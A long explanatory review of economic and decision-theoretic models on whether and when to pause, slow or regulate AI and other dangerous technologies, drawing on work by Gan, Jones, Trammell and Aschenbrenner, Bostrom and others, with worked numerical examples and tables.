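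Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period. A regulator might allow 100,000 users this year and plan to allow a million next year, then raise or lower next year's cap as evidence comes in. The firm pays nothing while it stays below the cap, but it may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it made the decision alone, using only the information it has.

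The first theorem shows that this policy is robust, meaning that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the degrees of eagerness the model allows. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan, so no policy can guarantee more than that plan achieves. A better-informed firm can depart from the plan only by going more slowly. It will do so if it has bad news, or if it wants to be able to stop in case bad news arrives. Because the firm is more eager than society, any reason strong enough to slow the firm is strong enough for society too, so the firm's caution never leaves society worse off than the plan would.

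The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement for the rest of it would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy with this property. For instance, a policy that rewards a firm for scaling up to the cap is not time-consistent. Once the firm was partway there, the regulator would do better to remove the reward, so that the firm could stop early if it had bad news.

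The theorems establish the form of the policy, not how strict it should be. An optimistic regulator, or one who expects to learn mostly from use, may set a limit that allows rapid growth. A cap cannot help if the firm is more cautious than society, since a cap can only slow the firm down. The model has only one firm, so it does not show what happens when a rival outside the regulator's reach keeps going.

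In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 seemed premature in hindsight. They argue that further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. This outcome is evidence about the technology, but it does not show that the risk was worth taking at the time. In the first section's worked case, waiting is the better choice even though adopting immediately turns out well 80% of the time.

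### Waiting to make a technology safer

In the model so far, waiting helps only by revealing whether a technology is harmful. Waiting can also give people time to reduce the harm, for example by passing laws, developing vaccines or doing research on AI safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by letting a harmful technology become a good one at some rate over time. The rate may be lower at larger scales, where harms are harder to fix. Both theorems still hold, with a speed limit that accounts for this extra benefit of waiting.

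This changes one conclusion of the worked case, where waiting a year lowered the expected value from 2 to 0.4 because society learned nothing in that time. If researchers have a probability *r* of making a harmful technology safe during the year, waiting is worth 0.4 + 7.6*r*, which exceeds 2 when *r* is above 21%. This holds even if society never finds out whether the technology was harmful to begin with.

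Gan analyzes this kind of waiting by modeling an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research, and safety research. He measures the risk of irreversibly losing human control with a hazard rate, the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Part of this risk is state risk, which builds up while an AI model of a given capability is in operation. The rest is transition risk, which comes from each advance to a stronger model. Pausing development stops the transition risk but not the state risk.

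Suppose that after the pause the company follows the same path as before, only later. An extra month of pause then lowers the total risk if

*m* × *A* > *w*.

*A* is the total hazard over the rest of development. *m* is roughly the fraction of *A* that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard from continuing to run the present model for that month. A pause is therefore most useful when safety research is productive, most of the hazard is still to come and the present model is fairly safe.

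### A pause that cuts the risk from 75% to 40%

Gan illustrates the rule with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario runs from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

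The company pauses for a year at the start. Each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so twelve months reduce it from 1.386 to 0.493. Running the first model for that year adds only 0.018, because that model is still fairly safe. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The fall to 40% is an assumption based on the AI Futures Project's judgment of what would happen under a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that policy as equivalent to a one-year pause, then works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to achieve the same result. Nobody has measured that productivity. The next table applies Gan's formula to less productive research, still assuming a 75% risk at full speed.

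| Later hazard removed by a month of research | Chance of catastrophe after a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 40% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 2.1% | 67% |
| None | 76% |

The starting figure is also disputed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk range from 5% to 10%, though these are not for the same 18 months. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the same pause would reduce it to about 4%. That is a larger proportional reduction, but it lowers the risk by only 6 percentage points instead of 35, for the same year of lost benefits.

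The example also assumes that computing power stops growing during the pause, that the danger ends once the strongest AI arrives, and that lessons from the first model protect equally well against much stronger ones. The last assumption matters a lot. In a version where the company moves its capability research into safety during the pause, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 points if all the knowledge carries over and by 44 if half of it is lost.

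### When to pause

In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so the value of a pause depends heavily on when it happens. With safety research at its usual level, a one-month pause at the start removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard, but from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good. By then the existing model is already dangerous, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

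This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to reach superintelligence quickly and pause just before deployment. One argument for pausing late is that researchers can learn more about safety from stronger models, but Gan finds that this alone does not justify a late pause. Even if research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time for a one-year pause is still the start. If half the early knowledge is also lost, the best time moves to month 9, but this only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

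Unlike an early pause, slower development keeps a company longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. If safety research achieves nothing, the extra time only adds risk. One rule in Gan's comparison delays development by a year by cutting the share of computing power for capability research. When safety research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

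### Promising both safety and speed

A government may want to limit the hazard in any month, and also limit the delay so that a rival does not catch up. Gan shows that it can meet both limits only if safety research is productive enough. His example caps the hazard at 0.049 a month across three companies and allows no stage of development to arrive more than a year late. Without safety research, the final model would have a hazard about 57 times the cap. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, and research as productive as in the 40% example, reducing the hazard to the cap would take 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57% as productive as that, no policy could meet both limits.

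Gan proposes that the company put all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follow its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so it can match the old pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as in the 40% example. At that level, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for two and a half years and so lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

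A hazard cap can backfire if the government is wrong about how productive the research is. Gan simulates a company that meets the cap by slowing down. If research is only a quarter as productive as expected, the company has to slow so much that the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 95%. Although the cap makes each month safer, the extra months with dangerous models add more risk than it removes.

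### When developers and regulators disagree

Developers often consider their technology safer than regulators do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies how to regulate such developers. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or first try it on a limited number of users. A trial with more users is more likely to produce information, but each additional user raises that likelihood by less than the last. After the trial, the developer can withdraw the system.

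Making developers pay for any harm they cause may not stop them from releasing a system that a regulator would hold back. Suppose a system would bring benefits of 6, and the regulator sees a 20% chance of harm worth 40. The expected harm is 8, so the regulator would not release it. A developer who puts the chance at 5% expects to pay only 2 and would release it. The problem is worse if the developer would go bankrupt before paying the full damages.

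An upfront tax based on the regulator's estimate can prevent a bad final release, but it does not ensure a trial of the right size. An optimistic developer expects favourable results, so it overvalues the trial and runs it on too many people. To correct this with a tax, the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes avoid this problem because the firms and planner in their model agree about the probability of a disaster.

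Guerreiro and colleagues show that direct limits work better. The regulator allows immediate release if the expected benefits to society exceed the expected harms. Otherwise, the developer must run a trial with a limited number of users, after which the regulator approves the system or orders its withdrawal. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so will run the largest trial allowed. The regulator can therefore reach the best outcome without knowing the developers' beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer voluntarily limiting a release.

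The result depends on being able to withdraw the system. The paper models irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator must approve or forbid the system on current evidence. This is too simple, because even if the people in a trial could never give up the technology, the results could still protect everyone else, as they do in Gans's model.

It also applies only to systems that already exist. The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles), which was revised in 2024, lets developers choose how far to go beyond existing technology. Trials and approval then no longer guarantee the best outcome, because developers may build riskier systems than society would want. A regulator could threaten to ban any system that went too far, but the threat would not be credible, because once a developer had paid to build a system worth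 having, the regulator would be better off allowing it.

### When each model favours waiting

| Model | Conditions that favour waiting | Conditions that favour earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Gans | Adoption is irreversible, and a laboratory can find the harm | Only use reveals the harm, and society can withdraw the technology |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Scaling up is irreversible, and time brings either information or remedies | Society learns mainly by scaling up, and the likely harm is small compared with the gains |
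| Gan | Safety research removes more future hazard than the pause adds | Safety research is unproductive, or the existing model is already dangerous |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Expected harm exceeds expected benefit, and a small trial can show whether full release is safe | Expected benefit already exceeds expected harm |

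## What delay does to survival and to lives saved

In most of the models so far, society survives its mistakes and can learn from them, but extinction would leave no one to learn. How much delay the risk of extinction justifies depends on what people give up by waiting and on how safe they are in the meantime.

### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, *T*, to run it. Over that time, consumption per person grows by a factor of e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk. If humanity survives, it switches the AI off and keeps the higher consumption forever. Without the AI, there is no growth and no risk.

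Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and whose year of life is worth about $250,000. The expected loss from running the AI for a year is then 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and the gain is 10%. Society should keep going until *v* reaches 10.

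The value of life, *v*, rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar does them less good. How quickly it rises depends on relative risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, a 10% rise in consumption brings the same benefit to rich and poor, and consumption must grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. At a risk aversion of 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57%.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
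|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% of consumption, and society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these levels of risk aversion it has. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

Under the formula, faster growth can justify running an AI for longer, so a faster transformation does not necessarily call for more delay. With a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, an AI that produces growth of 6% or less is not worth running. One that produces 10% growth is worth running for 4.5 years, and one that produces 17% growth for 5.6 years. At higher growth rates the period shortens, but only because people get rich sooner and then have more to lose. If the yearly risk instead rises in proportion to growth, society runs the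 AI for less time and accepts the same total risk.

### When the technology also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. With a risk aversion of 2, the future at 2% growth is worth about 325 years of present consumption per person, and the future at 10% growth is worth about 342. Society should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the value only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%, because wellbeing has an upper limit when risk aversion is above 1.

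Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than faster growth does. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra income does. They also offset the risk directly, because for an individual, a chance of dying in an extinction is much like a chance of dying of cancer.

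In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious only if AI leaves death rates unchanged. In that case, the acceptable risk of extinction falls to zero as the planner stops discounting the future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises to about 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. Jones holds the birth rate constant in this calculation, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

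These large figures depend on the assumption that society must either adopt the AI now or never adopt it. If society could have the same medicine fifty years later at a much lower risk, a planner who cared equally about all generations would wait. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research and that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling.

### Standing still can be dangerous too

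Jones's model assumes that the world is perfectly safe without the AI, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a world with dangerous technology is already at risk. Nuclear weapons, for example, would remain even if physics stopped advancing. They pose a state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in its current state, so people who want humanity to survive have a reason to move beyond that state.

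Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2024 version begins with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress takes humanity through the same levels but leaves less time for a catastrophe at each. Suppose a dangerous stage lasts a century at the present speed, with a hazard of 0.5% a year, and the world is safe afterwards. Humanity then has a 61% chance of surviving. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance is 78%. If progress stops halfway through the stage, the hazard continues indefinitely and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

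Going back to an earlier level of technology would not help either. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but a society that returned to it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

If the hazard never falls, a catastrophe is inevitable at any speed of progress. Faster progress cannot make it more likely, but it can make it happen sooner, which matters to people alive at the time. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post, objects that the case for acceleration may fail if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high, as it may be with advanced AI. If the world could stop progress at a hazard of 0.01% a year, it would have a 99% chance of surviving the next century but only a 37% chance of surviving the next ten thousand years. Stopping would suit people who care mainly about their own lifetimes and their grandchildren's,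 but those who want humanity to last indefinitely would have to go through the peak in risk at some point.

### Why wealth can buy safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect the danger to pass. To supply one, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for example by banning risky methods of production or paying for pandemic detection. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows, people consume *A* × *x* and the hazard is proportional to

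*A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, where *β* > *α* > 0 and *β* > 1.

For a given *x*, better technology is more dangerous. But because *β* is greater than *α*, a society becomes safer if it keeps consumption steady as its technology improves. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, for instance, doubling *A* and halving *x* leaves consumption unchanged and halves the hazard.

In this model, the planner does best by keeping the yearly hazard at about 1/(*βW*), where *W* is the value of humanity's whole future measured in years of present consumption. With Jones's figures and a risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption roughly doubles *W*, so the planner accepts about half as much risk. With a risk aversion of 1, doubling consumption reduces the accepted risk by only about a tenth. A poor society adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive because it badly needs the income, while a rich one spends heavily on safety because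 it has less use for more income and more to lose.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises and then falls as technology advances, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. If risk aversion is high enough, risk falls so quickly that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner. Even the prospect of faster growth helps, because a more valuable future justifies more protection today.

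Aschenbrenner (2020) concluded from an earlier model that even a short stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. The later claims are more qualified. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) lead with the simpler point that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology. By December 2024, they had limited the claim to accelerations that affect every sector equally and given transition risk its own section. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which rate of growth minimises risk, and answer that it is typically positive and "may easily be high".

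### When speed itself is the danger

If each step to a new technology carries a fixed transition risk, taking the steps sooner does not change the total risk. Only stopping permanently would avoid the risk of later steps. But hurried steps may be more dangerous than careful ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explain that faster growth raises the total transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth still lowers state risk, so the safest speed is between the slowest and the fastest.

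To see how the two risks trade off, suppose that the state risk is 0.1% a year, and that 2% growth adds a transition risk of 0.05% a year. Assume also that doubling the growth rate quadruples the transition risk, and that the world becomes safe once technology has improved tenfold.

| Growth rate | Years until safety | Yearly state risk | Yearly transition risk | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
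| 0.5% | 461 | 0.1% | 0.003% | 38% |
| 2% | 115 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 16% |
| 2.8% | 81 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10% | 23 | 0.1% | 1.25% | 27% |

In this example, the safest speed is where the two yearly risks are equal. It would be zero if there were no state risk, but any state risk makes it positive, because a society that barely moves is exposed to that risk for centuries. The example also shows when a faster transformation does strengthen the case for delay. Slowing growth from 10% to 3% would save lives here, while slowing it from 2% to 0.5% would more than double the risk.

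Acceleration can also raise risk if safeguards don't keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a hazard that grows with technology but falls as protective policies and tools improve at their own pace. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, humanity might have a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows faster than linearly with time, the safeguards never catch up and a catastrophe becomes certain. The research pause in Gan's model gives safeguards time to catch up. Whether speed helps therefore depends largely on whether safety comes from better technology in general or from safeguards that take time to develop however fast technology advances.

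### Thorstad's doubts

The astronomer Carl Sagan and others have argued that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which risk will fall and stay low. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of one of his papers, he regards Aschenbrenner's 2020 model as the best argument for the idea, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger, when technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Consuming less can cut pollution, but it would not erase the knowledge of how to build a virus.

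Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that advocates have largely asserted the time of perils without a strong defence, and they believe their newer model avoids this objection. The model does make technology the source of the danger, but it also assumes that *β* is greater than *α*, which means that a society can always reduce risk faster than new threats add to it if it spends enough on safety. Nobody has measured either number. If *α* were larger, even a society that held its consumption steady would face a growing hazard as its technology advanced.

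The model also assumes a single planner who acts for everyone. Real governments may each leave others to pay for safety, and a rich world might remain dangerous if one careless country can cause a pandemic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures can make acceleration harmful. The case that risk will fall as the world gets richer is therefore plausible for dangers that spending can control, but much weaker for those that a few people can cause.

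### Bostrom's 97% threshold

Bostrom asks how long people alive today can expect to live, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether humanity survives. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if developed successfully, would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds die each year. At that rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

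If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, launching now increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life. Launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

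The limit would rise to 98.6% if life afterwards were twice as good, and fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life of the same quality.

In a reply to readers on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, Bostrom said the model shows only that life expectancy would rise despite a 97% risk, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model also compares launching now with never launching, although people could wait for a safer launch.

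### How long to wait

Bostrom next supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If *p* is the current risk and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

*r* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

The left side is the risk that research removes. The right side is roughly the 2.5% annual chance of dying before the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. The best time to launch is when *p* has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The table gives this level of risk and the best delay for several starting points.

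| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 5% risk | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% | Delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
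| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but his formula gives the higher figure.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, people who wait face a 2.5% risk of dying each year and gain almost nothing. When it is fast, the launch risk soon becomes so low that further delay adds little. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate. From a starting launch risk of 50%, for example, the best delay is zero if research removes 1% of the risk each year, 9.4 years if it removes 10%, and 1.7 years if it removes 90%.

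Bostrom then varies what people value. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, discounting the future at 3% a year raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because people care less about the distant centuries that a success would bring. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is also worth less than the one before, the best delay rises to 8.4 years, and society launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone. Discounting matters more when there is no safety progress. If the risk stays at 50% and quality of life does not improve, people with a 3% discount rate should never launch.

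### Why hurry first and pause later

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom argues that it will speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system instead of weaker predecessors and use it to help with their work. He expects these gains to shrink as researchers solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers it to about 10.5%. Another year would lower it by only half a percentage point, which is too little to justify the deaths during that year.

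The same reasoning favours building the system quickly. Suppose it would normally take five years to build, and safety work reduces the risk by only 5% a year until then. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build the system at once, if that is possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Superintelligence then arrives 3.7 years earlier than it would have on the normal schedule with no pause. But if the starting risk is 80%, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

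Tests during the pause can lengthen or shorten it. In the five-year scenario, adding tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, good results let society launch about two years sooner. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The case for a late pause assumes a burst of safety progress and a finished system that does little harm before its launch. Gan's model favours an early pause partly because powerful AI is dangerous while companies run it. Bostrom considers a milder version of this problem, in which the system's existence doubles the death rate, for instance by helping people make weapons. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause then shrinks from 1.3 years to about half a year.

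### Who would live longer

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years, which Bostrom said he chose somewhat arbitrarily as an illustration. If superintelligence extends life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, his formula gives much longer delays. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 10.8 years instead of 8 months. With a starting risk of 50%, it is 19.5 years instead of 9.4.

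Several readers objected that ordinary research on ageing might succeed without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that delay would then do less harm. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, if the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would be 6.3 years.

The benefits would also be unequal. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Jones likewise finds that people with low incomes would accept more risk for growth. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed. That conclusion holds only if the worst off would receive the treatments. One reader asked whether the gamble would still be worthwhile if only a few thousand billionaires lived for 1,400 years.

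### Counting future people

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who does not yet exist. He does not defend this as the correct moral view, but says it might be part of a more plausible one. In the earlier *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took the impersonal view, which also counts future people, and showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk would lose an expected hundredth of that future, as much as a delay of ten million years.

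On this view, the chance that something else destroys humanity first limits how long to wait, and the deaths of existing people hardly limit it at all. Bostrom's formula still applies if *m*₀ is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and *m*₁ is zero, which assumes that superintelligence would end that risk. The next table uses the formula to compare the two views when research reduces the risk from superintelligence by 10% a year.

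| Who counts | Assumption | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Existing people | Life expectancy rises to 60 years | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| All future people | Other extinction risks of 1% a year | 8.7% | 7.9 years | 16.6 years |
| All future people | Other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

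Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One reader of the LessWrong version recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction would drop from about 19% to 6%.

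Thorstad's doubts also apply to the impersonal argument. Humanity can expect a billion-year future only if the risk falls almost to zero and stays there. If it still faced a 0.1% risk every year after the launch, it could expect to last only about a thousand years. Removing one percentage point of risk would then justify a delay of ten years instead of ten million. So if the time of perils never ends, the case for a very long delay is much weaker, and so is the case for hurrying through the danger.

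### Values and facts

Whether to count future people is a question of values, and so is whether a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones treats the two as equally bad but says that many people would think the risk to everyone is worse, which would make them more cautious. A reader of Bostrom's paper made the same point, noting that its simple model would also justify killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed among people, and that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not.

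The speed of safety research, the years of life that superintelligence would add and the size of the other dangers are matters of fact, although nobody can measure them yet. Risk aversion is only partly a matter of fact. Economists can estimate how averse people are to risking their own money, but no measurement can settle whether a planner should apply the same attitude to humanity's survival.

People with different values may still agree on what to do. In every row of the last table, an immediate launch is better if the risk is below 0.9%, and at least some delay is better if it is above 19%. Between those figures, whether to wait at all depends on whose lives count, how much longer people would live and how dangerous the world is without superintelligence.

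## The argument from a short dangerous period before advanced AI

In Bostrom's calculations, other threats to humanity are a reason to launch superintelligence sooner. These threats may also be a reason to delay the technologies behind them, such as methods for engineering viruses, until AI can help people defend against them. This argument is a version of the claim that a faster transformation strengthens the case for delay, but it concerns how soon advanced AI arrives.

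### Who makes the argument

Shulman (2020) makes the clearest case that the danger will be temporary, in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*. He describes a dangerous period that begins when people can make catastrophic biological weapons and ends when society deploys defences that work against any pathogen. If advanced AI arrives this century, it would limit how long that period can last by making such defences affordable.

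A delay has a lasting effect only if the dangerous period eventually ends. If the risk never fell, a two-year delay would only postpone an eventual catastrophe. But a society that avoids two dangerous years will not face them later if the risk falls to almost nothing once the defences exist.

Shulman does not recommend delay, and he thinks humanity would probably get through some years or decades of vulnerability safely. Clancy goes further and suggests briefly delaying dangerous biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning more widely. It argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and that people may want to postpone some problems until superintelligence can help. For example, countries could agree for now not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system. But the paper lists highly destructive technologies among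 the problems that could arise before superintelligence can help, so people would have to delay them deliberately.

The argument can also be made without AI. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt predicts that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will be able to get the information they need to start a pandemic on their own. He recommends delaying access to the most dangerous agents while governments build systems to detect outbreaks and prevent nearly all infections. The length of this delay depends on how quickly people build the defences, which they can control better than when advanced AI arrives.

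Both versions depend on the order in which technologies arrive. The forum post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes this from the benefit of having a technology later. Delaying all of biology by two years would gain nothing if it also delayed the defences by two years. This is one reason Shulman favours defences such as cheap genetic sequencing and sealed buildings, which do not require researchers to study every possible attack.

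### A larger share is not a larger saving

Suppose, for illustration, that a method for engineering viruses, once published, carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year until defences arrive. Adding up the yearly risks gives a total of about 4% if the defences are 20 years away and about 1% if they are five years away.

Suppose journals can delay publication by two years. This averts 0.4 percentage points of risk no matter when the defences arrive. That is a tenth of the total risk if they are 20 years away and two fifths if they are five years away. The delay prevents the same number of expected deaths in both cases. The share is larger when AI is near only because the total risk is smaller, so it doesn't make delay more valuable.

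If advanced AI arrives early, it can still strengthen the case for delay by reducing the benefits that delay gives up. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 500 million people, so that reducing its probability by 0.4 percentage points saves 2 million lives on average. Suppose also that the method has medical uses that save 100,000 lives in the first year, 200,000 in the second and so on, until AI can provide the same treatments without it. A two-year delay loses the last two yearly totals in that series, which are smaller if AI arrives sooner.

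| | AI in 20 years | AI in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by the delay | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Lives lost because medicine improves later | 3.9 million | 0.9 million |
| Better choice | Publish now | Delay |

Delay is the better choice when AI is near because the medical benefits grow over time while the yearly risk stays the same. If the method saved the same number of people every year, a two-year delay would lead to as many deaths whether AI arrived soon or late. If the yearly risk grew at the same rate as the benefits, an earlier arrival of AI would reduce the total benefits and the total risk by the same proportion and leave the decision unchanged.

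The result also depends on whether AI would supply the benefits lost to delay. An example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests it might. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today helps only until then, after which AI will achieve far more than the early efforts did. But the paper also predicts that AI will speed up research less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Institutions can add further delays. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

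The defences may therefore arrive before medicine catches up. In the illustration, if the defences take five years but AI takes ten to provide the same treatments, the delay leads to 1.9 million additional deaths and is barely worthwhile.

### Withholding information when AI is near

Biosecurity experts already disagree about how much dangerous information to withhold. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, spoke to more than a dozen of them for *Anonymous answers*. One recommends sharing information more widely but responsibly, while another would disclose it publicly only when absolutely necessary.

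People also disagree about how advanced AI affects the case for withholding information. One view is that withholding will become less useful, because AI models will soon give the same information to anyone who asks. The forum post *AIxBio looks pretty bad* supports part of this view. It argues that access controls are unlikely to succeed, partly because developers cannot build robust safeguards into open-source models, and that biodefence is more promising.

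The reply is that an early arrival of AI may concentrate the same risk, or more, in a shorter period. If AI helps attackers use a published method, each year of secrecy prevents more harm. The illustration can include both effects by assuming that AI assistance raises the yearly risk to 0.8% and that AI rediscovers the method after six months.

| Defences arrive in | Yearly risk | Total risk if published now | Time gained by withholding | Risk averted |
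|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.2% | 4% | 2 years | 0.4 points |
| 5 years | 0.2% | 1% | 2 years | 0.4 points |
| 5 years | 0.2% | 1% | 6 months | 0.1 points |
| 5 years | 0.8% | 4% | 2 years | 1.6 points |
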